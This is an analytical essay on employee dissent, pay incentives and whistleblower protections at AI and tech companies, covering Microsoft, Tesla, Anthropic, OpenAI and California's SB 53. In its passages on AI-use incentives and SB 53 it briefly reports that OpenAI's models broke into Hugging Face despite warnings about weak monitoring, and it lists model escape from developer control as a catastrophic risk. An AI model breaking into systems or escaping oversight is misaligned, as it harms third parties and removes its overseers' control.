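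On 25 September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company did so because its terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and Covington had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The investigators examined only Microsoft's own business records, because the company treats customers' data as private. They could check how much storage the ministry used, but not listen to recordings or trace what the military did with them.

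The withdrawal was partial, and Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including language translation. The company cited press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. As with Project Maven, the objectors had more effect on their employer's conduct than on the military's capabilities.

The Guardian's report was probably the decisive event, since the second review began within days of it and investigated its specific claims. Employees had been raising the same risks since 2024, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). If that is right, Microsoft had more than a year's warning from its own staff. But the claim comes from investors campaigning for a shareholder vote, and a warning about a risk is not evidence that a particular unit was storing phone calls. The two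 reviews don't contradict each other, because the first was mainly about targeting and the second about surveillance. Still, employees' protests may have made it harder for Microsoft to ignore the new evidence, and Smith began his September message by acknowledging that many employees cared about the subject.

The investors wrote that the four August dismissals "appear retaliatory". Most employers would dismiss staff for occupying an executive's office, whatever the cause, so the dismissals are weak evidence that Microsoft punishes criticism. The investors made a more troubling allegation in the same document, citing a Bloomberg report that Microsoft flagged internal emails containing words like "Gaza", deleted some internal posts about the protests and asked the FBI for help. Flagging emails for such words can affect people who have broken no rule, and it could make them wary of any channel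 the company runs.

### The Trusted Technology Review

Smith announced the new form to all employees on 5 November 2025, in a message reproduced in Microsoft's *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025). The form is part of the Microsoft Integrity Portal, an internal site where staff already reported workplace misconduct, legal and ethical concerns, and security problems. An employee chooses "Trusted Technology Review" as the type of report and can then describe practices they believe may violate the company's policies on developing and deploying technology.

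Employees can report anonymously, and Microsoft's standard rule against retaliation applies. The Trusted Technology group, which operates the portal, follows up and passes information to other teams "where appropriate". Microsoft planned to cover the form in its annual staff training for the year beginning in July 2026.

Placing the form in the portal helps because staff already know the site and can object to a contract without first going to a manager who may have a sales target for it. But neither the November message nor the June 2026 summary sets a deadline for a reply, offers an appeal or gives the group power to suspend a contract during a review. OpenAI's policy does set a deadline for misconduct reports.

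Microsoft has published no figures on how many people have used the form, what they reported or what happened as a result. The June 2026 summary, published seven months after the launch, describes the procedure but gives no numbers or examples. Microsoft could publish totals without identifying anyone.

In the same message, Smith said that Microsoft was strengthening the review it does before signing contracts that need additional human rights checks. This could matter more than the form, because before signing, the company has no customer to cut off and no revenue to lose, so it can withdraw easily. Ease of withdrawal seemed to matter in Google's disputes too. By June 2026 the work was "well underway" and focused on national security contracts, but Microsoft gave no completion date. It was also re-examining how it handles security clearances outside the United States. Clearances could limit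 the form's usefulness, since an employee with a foreign clearance may not be free to tell headquarters what a military customer is doing.

Investors were a second audience for the announcement. Microsoft filed Smith's message with the US securities regulator because it concerned a shareholder proposal for a report on the company's human rights checks. The vote was due a month later. The board opposed the proposal, saying in a statement quoted by The National (2025) that Microsoft already had a "robust" programme in line with international standards. Shareholders rejected it, but it won more than 26% of the vote. They will vote on a similar proposal on 8 December 2026. Its backers hold over $300 million of Microsoft shares, almost four times as much as the year before.

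### Objecting to the policy itself

The form suits an employee who thinks Microsoft is breaking its own rules. Someone who had noticed signs of mass surveillance on Azure in early 2025 could have used it, because the terms of service already prohibited such surveillance. An employee who thinks Microsoft should sell nothing to the Israeli military has no violation to report, because company policy allows those sales. Someone who thinks the rules on military AI are too weak has no violation to report either.

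The boundary is less strict than it looks, because some of Microsoft's policies are very broad. The company has committed to respecting human rights under the UN's guiding principles for business. An employee could argue that a lawful contract breaks that commitment, even if no specific rule forbids it. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how the Trusted Technology group interprets the policy. Microsoft publishes no decisions, so employees can't look up how the group has treated similar cases. Microsoft can also change a policy, as Google did when it removed its pledge not to work on weapons.

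Microsoft could widen its form to cover dangers that don't involve a rule violation, as OpenAI did with its reporting policy in January 2026. That would help someone who had noticed such a danger, but it would be less useful to someone who disagrees with the rules. Staff who investigate violations normally have no authority to rewrite company policy, and executives cannot tell from an anonymous report how many people agree with it.

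An objection to policy has to reach the people who set the policy, and they need a reason to answer it. The review body that Turner proposed at Google would have given executives a reason, but Microsoft's form does not. Microsoft's response to the Azure dispute also separated breaches of policy from objections to the policy itself. The company withdrew the services that it believed were being used against its terms, but rejected the protesters' main demand, which would have required a different policy.

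## What companies publish about pay and targets

US law requires listed companies to publish how they pay their top executives, so outsiders can estimate how much security affected the pay of Microsoft's chief executive. They have to disclose far less about the managers and engineers who prepare a launch, and private companies publish even less.

### Who has to disclose what

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rules, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), a listed company must report the pay of its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other best-paid executive officers. It must also report the pay of up to two people who would have been among those three if they had still been executives at the end of the year. The proxy statement contains tables of salaries, bonuses and shares, and a discussion of how the board decided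 on them. That discussion usually includes the measures used to set bonuses.

For ordinary employees, the pay rules require companies to disclose little more than the median employee's total pay and how it compares with the chief executive's. That figure doesn't show what employees had to achieve. A company can give a team a target for daily users, or lower an engineer's rating for missing a launch date, without mentioning either in its proxy statement.

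Private companies don't have to publish proxy statements, so OpenAI doesn't have to disclose even its executives' bonus measures. If it goes public, it will. Small and newly listed companies can follow lighter disclosure rules unless their revenue exceeds $1.25 billion, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*. OpenAI wouldn't qualify, because its revenue is about forty times that amount.

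On 13 November 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026) proposed to reduce these disclosures. Companies would have to name only two executives, the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of typically five or more. At an AI company, the executives no longer named could include the heads of products, research or security, who are closer to a launch decision than the finance chief is. The discussion of pay would have to address only three topics. Companies could still publish more, and Morrison Foerster expects some investors to ask them to. If the SEC adopts the proposal in 2027, most companies would first have to follow it in their 2029 proxy statements.

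An earlier proposal, from May 2026, would let about 80% of public companies disclose less, including by omitting the discussion of pay. Nearly every company in the S&P 500 would remain under the full rules, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026). Particle News' *SEC proposes two tier filer overhaul that would narrow full disclosure rules* mentions a five-year "seasoning period" for companies that have just gone public. If this means that the full rules apply only after five years on the market, Anthropic and OpenAI could list without explaining what their executives' bonuses depend on.

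### Bonuses for adopting AI

Few boards have made AI a separate part of executive pay. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* describes a review of about 2,500 proxy statements from 2026 by the consultancy Pearl Meyer. The review found 58 companies, or 2%, that used AI in their executives' incentives. Of those 58, 12%, or about seven companies, had an explicit AI metric. Another 60% included AI in a broader goal, such as modernising the company's technology, and 28% considered it when assessing individual executives.

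The 2% figure understates how much AI affects pay. A company that sells AI already measures its success through revenue and profit, so it has little need for a separate AI metric. Haggerty makes a similar point about companies that expect AI to improve their ordinary financial results.

Most of the companies that do single out AI reward executives for adopting it. The table combines Haggerty's anonymous examples with some from 2025 proxy statements, which Batish and Gordon collected for the data company Equilar in *AI as a Performance Metric*.

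| Company | What the executives must do | Weight in the plan | What it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qorvo (chips) | Explore and deploy AI tools to raise productivity | 20% | Adoption |
| Ralph Lauren (clothing) | Improve on a scorecard of executives' AI literacy and "enablement" | Adjusts the bonus | Adoption |
| An industrial company | Increase the use of AI across the company | About 5% | Adoption |
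| Juniper Networks (network equipment) | "Win the AI opportunity" | 10% | Revenue |
| Cognizant (IT services) | Develop and advance generative AI | – | New products and services |
| Recursion (drug research) | Lead the use of data and AI in developing treatments | About 16.7% | New products and services |
| An unnamed company | Write guidelines for using AI and manage its risks | Part of an individual assessment | Safety, broadly understood |

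The last row is the closest either publication comes to an AI safety incentive. None of their examples depends on the number of AI incidents or on a model's results in safety tests. One financial company rewards AI "governance", but in the same programme as adoption and deployment milestones. An executive there might therefore make up for weak governance by deploying quickly. Microsoft's security score avoids that problem because it is a separate part of its executives' bonuses.

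Ralph Lauren announced that its AI scorecard would replace measures of citizenship and sustainability in its bonus plan for the 2026 financial year. The industrial company also removed an environmental and social measure to make room for AI. Both companies dropped measures that were partly about people outside the company, though two cases don't establish a trend, and neither shows that a board stopped caring about its effects on outsiders. A bonus plan can hold only so many measures before each becomes too small to matter, so an AI safety measure would have to compete with others for a place.

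Adoption is also a poor measure of success. Haggerty warns that a deployment target can reward executives for rolling out tools that nobody uses. At a clothing company this mostly wastes money, but the risk is greater when the executive's target is to put an AI product on public roads.

### Tesla's award for Elon Musk

Tesla's shareholders approved such an award for Elon Musk, its chief executive, on 6 November 2025. Of the votes cast for or against, about 77% were in favour. Under the agreement in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), Musk can earn up to 423.7 million shares by September 2035, in twelve equal portions. The first portion requires Tesla to reach a market value of $2 trillion and meet any one of twelve operational goals. The second requires $2.5 trillion and any two goals, and the last requires $8.5 trillion and all twelve.

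Eight of the goals are levels of yearly profit before interest, tax and some other costs, from $50 billion to $400 billion. The other four are about products:

| Product goal | How Tesla counts it |
|---|---|
| 20 million vehicles | All deliveries since Tesla's first car |
| 10 million subscriptions to its driving software | Daily average over three months, without free trials |
| 1 million robots | Deliveries since September 2025 |
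| 1 million robotaxis | Daily average in commercial service over three months |

Musk can meet the goals in any order. If Tesla's market value is high enough, he could earn eight portions through profits alone, or four through the four product goals alone. He benefits only from growth in the share price above $334.09, its level on the day of the grant. If he earns every portion, each $1 increase in the share price above that level will be worth about $424 million to him.

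None of the four product goals includes a safety test. The driving software must be able to provide "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions", and a robotaxi must offer rides without a human driver in the vehicle. Neither definition sets a maximum crash rate. A car with a backup driver doesn't count as a robotaxi, so removing the driver brings Musk closer to the goal. Similarly, Uber's goal of logging more miles gave it a reason to use one operator per test car instead of two.

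Safety still matters indirectly. Tesla can't operate a million robotaxis for three months if regulators keep them off the road, as California did with Cruise's cars, and a series of crashes could reduce its market value. Musk also has ten years to meet the goals, so postponing a launch by six months need not cost him anything. His shares normally vest no earlier than March 2033, and he has to remain a senior executive until then, so he would probably still be at Tesla when the consequences of a reckless launch became clear.

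However, the agreement partly protects Musk from regulators. If an event outside Tesla's control makes it much harder to reach the goals for robots, robotaxis or driving software, he can earn shares without meeting all the goals normally required. Such events include new laws and enforcement policies that restrict these products. The exception applies only after September 2028, and only if Tesla's market value has averaged the required level for a full year. The clause leaves unclear whether it covers restrictions that regulators impose because of Tesla's own crashes. The board might decide that such a restriction was within the company's control. If it didn't, Musk would have less reason to fight a justified ban, since he could still earn the shares, but also less reason to prevent one by making the cars safer.

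Tesla could have added a safety condition without much difficulty. Musk receives the last two portions only if he also develops a succession plan that the board approves in good faith, so the directors were willing to make a very large sum depend on their own judgement. They could also have counted robotaxis only while the fleet had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

In an interview that Tesla filed with the SEC, its chair, Robyn Denholm, said of Musk's milestones, "It's the goals that the Company has as well." She didn't say whether Tesla uses them to judge its engineers, and the pay rules don't require Tesla to disclose that.

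### Shareholder proposals on pay

Shareholders can ask a board to add a measure to executive pay. At the meeting that approved Musk's award, they voted on a proposal for Tesla to set targets and study whether it could include sustainability in its senior executives' pay. Only about 9% of the votes for or against supported it. The proposal was not about AI safety, and investors who cared about robotaxi crashes may have seen no reason to vote for it. Still, the request was for little more than a study, and a proposal at Microsoft for a report on human rights checks won more than 26%.

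Such votes may become rarer. A federal rule, Rule 14a-8, currently requires companies to include shareholder proposals in their proxy statements if the proposals meet certain conditions. In September 2026, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) recommended abolishing the rule and leaving the matter to state law and each company's governing documents. By February 2026, companies had already asked the SEC for about 160 letters confirming that it would not object if they left out a proposal, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026).

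A shareholder vote on pay is usually advisory, so even a majority would not force a board to adopt a safety measure. But a proposal makes the board explain publicly why it hasn't adopted one. Without the federal rule, investors' ability to submit proposals might depend on the company's own documents.

### Anthropic's filing to go public

Anthropic published its first detailed pay figures on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The filing lists pay for only two of its seven co-founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, because Anthropic doesn't count the other five as executive officers. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each of the Amodeis received a salary of $654,167 in 2025, plus shares and options valued in the filing at about $13 million. KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made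 $18 million last year* (2026) gives a higher total for Dario Amodei and places it in the middle of the range for technology chief executives.

The grants the Amodei siblings received in 2026 are much larger. If Anthropic reaches a value of $2 trillion, each sibling's grants will be worth about $505 million. Most of the grants are share units that start to pay out once the company is listed, in quarterly instalments over several years, as long as the siblings still work there.

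These terms contain no condition on safety, revenue or launch dates. Safety could still affect pay, because a board can consider it when deciding the size of a grant, but the principle stated in the filing is parity: "Each co-founder is paid equal compensation." On the reported terms, a safety failure would therefore reduce the Amodeis' pay mainly by lowering the share price.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, equal pay means that founders don't lose money by doing work that is hard to measure. A founder who spends the year on safety research earns as much as one who spends it on products. By contrast, before SpaceX listed in June 2026, it gave Musk two awards that depend on the company's market value and on projects such as a colony on Mars and data centres in space.

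However, the founders' existing shares matter far more than their yearly pay. Gerut estimates that each founder's stake could be worth $21 billion to $30 billion. At that value, a 1% rise in the share price would add at least $210 million, 150 times the Amodeis' current salary of $1.4 million. Owning so much stock could make a founder more cautious if a scandal would lower the share price, or less cautious if a delay would. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges aren't legally binding, and a founder who plans to donate shares might still want them to be worth as much as possible.

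The filing also describes revenue targets unrelated to executive pay. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A long pause could then cost the company money from an investor as well as from customers. Anthropic could probably survive the loss, since it has $131 billion on hand according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts its future leases for computing power and infrastructure at $417 billion. Leases are hard to cut during a pause, so they could make stopping expensive even if executives had no bonus at stake.

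Anthropic also had to tell investors in its filing what could go wrong. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He took it to mean that Anthropic would not on its own slow the development of the most advanced AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to improve its own AI. The filing may be a poor guide to how Anthropic would act, because a company selling shares has reasons to sound normal and much of such a document is standard legal language. But new shareholders will have bought on the basis of it, and they will be less likely to complain about Anthropic later giving up revenue for safety if it clearly warned them.

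### What is visible below the top

For everyone else, the evidence comes from job advertisements, leaked messages and company meetings. OpenAI's *GTM Incentive Design*, an undated job advertisement, shows that the company uses quotas and incentive payments in its commercial ("go to market", or GTM) teams. The job pays $239,000 to $265,000 plus equity, and the person hired would help align team targets with "company growth priorities", track who meets them and manage changes to quotas during the year.

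A salesperson with a quota has a reason to dislike a delayed release, since nobody can sell a model that isn't available. The advertisement allows for quota changes during the year, so when OpenAI holds back a model for safety reasons, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it could lower the quotas of the staff who had expected to sell it. The advertisement doesn't specify when the company makes such changes. It also covers only commercial staff, so it is not evidence that OpenAI pays researchers or engineers by sales.

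OpenAI's best-known payments to technical staff did not depend on a published target. In August 2025, the day before the launch of GPT-5, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for about 1,000 people, roughly a third of the workforce. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*, reports that the most sought-after researchers would get several million dollars each, and engineers hundreds of thousands on average. Altman gave "movement in the market" as the reason for the award, and Meta had just hired several of OpenAI's researchers.

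OpenAI's retention awards covered some safety staff as well as people in applied engineering and scaling, so a talented researcher gives up less money by choosing safety work. But the company pays the awards quarterly over two years. If people who leave or lose their jobs forfeit the remaining payments, as is usual with retention awards, safety staff also have more to lose by falling out with their managers.

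Meta's leaders told an all-company meeting that ratings and bonuses would depend more on evidence of what employees had produced with AI, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta links employee AI usage to performance reviews & rewards*.

Rewarding employees for using AI puts less pressure on launch decisions than rewarding them for releasing products. Suppose one engineer's bonus depends on using AI tools and another's on launching a chatbot by June. In May, both find a dangerous flaw in the chatbot. The first engineer can argue for a delay, use AI to investigate the flaw and still earn the full bonus, while the second loses money if the launch is late. Rewarding AI use might help safety if the tools make it easier to write tests.

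The difference shrinks when a company rewards what people produce with AI, because a finished feature is more convincing evidence than a cancelled one. More code also means more work for reviewers, unless they too become faster. If only the coders get credit for the increase, reviewers may come under pressure to approve code more quickly.

Rewarding AI use also makes it riskier for employees to question the tools. An engineer may think an AI agent should not have access to the company's internal systems, and the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 gives some grounds for that worry. If the company counts AI use in performance reviews, an engineer who acts on that worry could get a worse rating, even if no product launch is at stake.

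## Reporting channels required by law, and how company policies compare

Most of the dissent channels described so far depend on promises that companies can change. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has protected some AI employees and required the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. It does much more for an employee who fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon than for one who thinks a chatbot is harming its users.

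### Who and what SB 53 covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The strongest protection is for "covered employees", the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. Such incidents include a death after a company loses control of a model, and harm caused by someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It isn't clear how many people this covers, and a court may have to decide. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, a narrow reading would include only staff who work on catastrophic risks, while a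 broad one could include anyone responsible for information security.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's safety and transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute by doing one of the following:

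- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. This kind of warning could qualify because loss of control is on the list, but only if the employees had good reason to fear harm on that scale. This part of the law would not cover the Google employees who objected to the Pentagon contract, because it excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

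### How reporting works, and what happens after retaliation

Covered employees can take a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. They need "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists, but not proof.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Every month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report. These rules are stricter than OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for replying to a safety report.

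LawAI points out that employees can use the internal process if they report in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects only those who also have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported fear could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. The law also doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out who made an anonymous report.

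An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons". While the case continues, a court can temporarily order the company to undo or postpone the punishment, and it must consider whether the punishment would discourage other employees from using their rights. If the employee wins, the court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

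This burden of proof could help a covered employee who loses part of a bonus because their report delayed a launch. OpenAI's policy probably offers no remedy in that case. Under SB 53, the company might have to show that the bonus would have fallen even without the report, which would be difficult if the report caused the delay. But the statute doesn't define retaliation, and the company could argue that holding everyone to the same target isn't retaliation.

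LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at only $10,000 per violation, one hundredth of the unvested equity at stake in the first section's example. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat to the company because a court can award damages.

### Two employees at the same company

Suppose a risk evaluator and a product engineer work for the same large developer in California. The evaluator finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous virus, and the company plans to release it next week anyway. The engineer finds that the company's chatbot has been encouraging distressed people to stop taking their medication. Hundreds may have been harmed, each in a separate conversation.

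| Question | Risk evaluator | Product engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a covered employee? | Yes | Probably not |
| Is the danger catastrophic under SB 53? | Yes, if one attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people | No; the harm is of the wrong kind and comes from many incidents |
| Can they safely report the danger to the attorney general? | Yes | Only if they reasonably believe the chatbot breaks a law |
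| Can they safely report that the company skipped a test required by its safety framework? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the company let them report anonymously? | Yes | Not clearly |
| Does SB 53 protect a post on social media? | No | No |

The engineer does have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. It covers any employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, whether to the government or to someone at the company with authority over them or the problem. But a chatbot can harm people without there being a clear violation of any law. The testers who doubted OpenAI's April 2025 update would have been in much the same position as the engineer.

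The row about the skipped test matters most for launch targets. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a team tries to meet a release date by skipping a test that the framework requires, the company has broken the law, and any employee can report it. The company could then face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which is about ten minutes of revenue for OpenAI. But this gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since vague commitments are harder to violate.

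The evaluator might keep the job and still see the model released. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change their behaviour.

SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators either, so it would have helped Tomek Korbak little. He says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. The law also doesn't protect employees of evaluation companies who report a danger.

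### New York, Illinois, Washington and the European Union

The product engineer would probably be better protected in New York, where, LawAI notes, the general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees. The law also protects reports of a danger to public health or safety when nobody has broken a law, even if the danger is of significant harm to only one person. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 add safety duties for AI developers, so employees in those states will have more violations they could report under general whistleblower law.

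Members of both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill gaps in existing law. Longterm Wiki still described it as a bill in February 2026.

The European Union has an online tool that lets people report suspected breaches of the AI Act directly to its AI Office. Protection for people who report breaches was due to begin in August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. It comes from an EU whistleblowing directive that also protects whistleblowers' relatives. LawAI thinks California's lack of protection for relatives could strongly discourage reports, because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

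### What companies disclose about their own policies

These laws mostly set minimum standards, and a company can offer its staff more. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, examined whistleblowing policies at eight companies for the winter 2025 edition of its safety index. At the time, only OpenAI had published one. Google answered that its code of conduct was public, but the institute didn't count this as a public whistleblowing policy.

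Four companies described their policies in the institute's survey:

| | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff report safety concerns that break no law? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the policy cover pressure to compromise safety? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover misleading statements about AI? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| When does it protect disclosures outside the company? | In all the situations listed | Only to a regulator | In all the situations listed | In all the situations listed |
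| Does it specify penalties for retaliation? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it specify how to investigate retaliation? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Pressure to compromise safety is the survey item most closely related to launch targets. It would cover an engineer whose manager wants to skip a test to save time. Three of the four companies said they included it. The survey also asked which forms of retaliation each policy explicitly bans. One company listed seven, including negative performance reviews and pay cuts, and another listed none.

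The companies wrote these descriptions themselves, and some are too favorable. The question about outside disclosures covered journalists and civil society groups as well as regulators. OpenAI claimed the fullest protection, but added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. Some answers are also out of date, because OpenAI has since rewritten its policy and Anthropic has published part of its own.

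AIWI started the "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025 to make such claims checkable. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign asks companies to publish first their whistleblowing policies and then evidence that the policies work. That evidence could include the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, and how many people who made reports later left the company.

By AIWI's count, four of six major developers (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral) had not published their whistleblowing policies by December 2025. In June 2026, the campaign's table listed only OpenAI as having met the first request. Anthropic was marked "No", perhaps because its published policy is incomplete or because nobody had updated the table. None of the six had met the second request, to publish whistleblowing statistics. Such statistics are fairly common in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024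 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published them.

### Anthropic's process for reporting breaches of its safety policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on how staff can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic was the second major AI company to publish such a policy and the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. AIWI calls the policy partial because other kinds of misconduct, including most violations of the law, come under policies that Anthropic had not made public.

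Anthropic staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. The reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they were about Kaplan's behaviour. Because the officer approves decisions to develop and release models, an employee who objected to a release might have had to report it to the person who had approved it. Kaplan and the president were also co-founders with large shareholdings, so they could lose a lot from a costly delay.

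Anthropic has since added recipients to its reporting policy. It revised the policy internally in February 2026 and published the new version on 24 March. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the revision also lets employees ask informally whether something might breach the RSP, which should help those who are unsure whether they have anything to report.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to the following:

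- Staff can choose who receives a report, and at least one of the options is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer.
- If the report concerns the officer's conduct, a board member must be among the recipients.
- The company investigates promptly, documents its findings and protects the reporter from retaliation.
- The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those that turn out to be unfounded.
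- If the company confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it tells the board promptly and may also tell the public.

Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers someone an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause can't stop them from raising those concerns or from revealing that the clause exists. People leaving OpenAI lacked this kind of protection before 2024.

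Employees also need information before they can object. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports, in which it explains why it thinks a model is safe enough, with at least 200 employees. All staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted version. Until July 2026 they received the unredacted version too, but the company changed this, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

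The main limit of Anthropic's process is that staff can use it only to report breaches of the RSP. A February 2026 rewrite of that policy removed some of the commitments the company could breach. The earlier version committed Anthropic to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new one separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It also introduced a safety roadmap whose goals are "not hard commitments". An employee who thinks Anthropic is abandoning a recommendation or missing a roadmap goal may therefore have no breach to report.

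For other safety concerns, Anthropic has a general forum where staff can suggest improvements and an emergency system for harmful uses of its products. Neither is described as anonymous.

The RSP also differs from the framework that SB 53 makes binding. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and in December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Breaching that framework violates state law, but breaching only the RSP may not, so an employee who reports an RSP breach might have to rely on Anthropic's promise of protection. Anthropic's reporting policy states that internal reports of RSP breaches are legally protected, but AIWI could not tell on what legal basis.

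Anthropic has said it will monitor how well people comply with its reporting policy and have it reviewed internally and externally. It has given METR some information on how staff use the channel but does not regularly publish figures.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X, which reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. His main charge, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, was that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

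Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. The size of the grant isn't public, but giving it up makes it harder to argue that he resigned for money.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, but two of its employees publicly agreed with Coxon. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, noted that Amodei followed this with a plan to keep building AI.

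Nothing public shows whether Coxon first raised his concerns through an internal channel. The anonymous channel would have suited them badly because he was objecting to Anthropic's whole strategy, and the RSP allows the company to keep developing more powerful models while its competitors do. SB 53 would probably not have protected him if he had stayed and published the same posts, because the law does not protect statements to the public and a pretraining researcher may not be a covered employee. The most useful protection for someone in his position was Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement terms.

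paddo concluded from Amodei's reply that the disagreement "was never about the facts". That seems largely right. Amodei and Coxon both thought the danger was serious, but they disagreed about what one company should do about it. The RSP gives Anthropic's argument: if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Coxon thought the race itself was irresponsible. A reporting channel is useful when leaders don't know about a danger. It's much less useful when they know about it and have decided to go ahead.

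The chief executive answered the resignation publicly within five days, which a confidential report would be unlikely to achieve, but there is no evidence that the resignation stopped a particular project. Colleagues publicly agreed that AI is dangerous, which suggests that Anthropic's staff felt freer to speak than OpenAI's staff did in the three dismissed researchers' account. But saying so reveals no confidential information, so it's a fairly easy test of a company's tolerance.

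### Should more people have protection?

SB 53's narrow coverage has some advantages. LawAI expects people who assess catastrophic risks for a living to make better-informed reports. If every employee could report any worry, officials might miss the serious cases among the trivial ones, especially since California's agencies still need to build expertise in AI. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Some complaints may have more to do with a personal grievance than with safety. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that technology companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or just a disgruntled employee.

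Companies can reasonably limit what employees publish to protect trade secrets, but that is a weak reason to limit who can write to the attorney general. SB 53 already exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets before sharing a report with other parts of government. Companies have even less reason to keep their reporting policies secret. AIWI argues that these policies describe procedures and rights, not technology that a competitor could copy.

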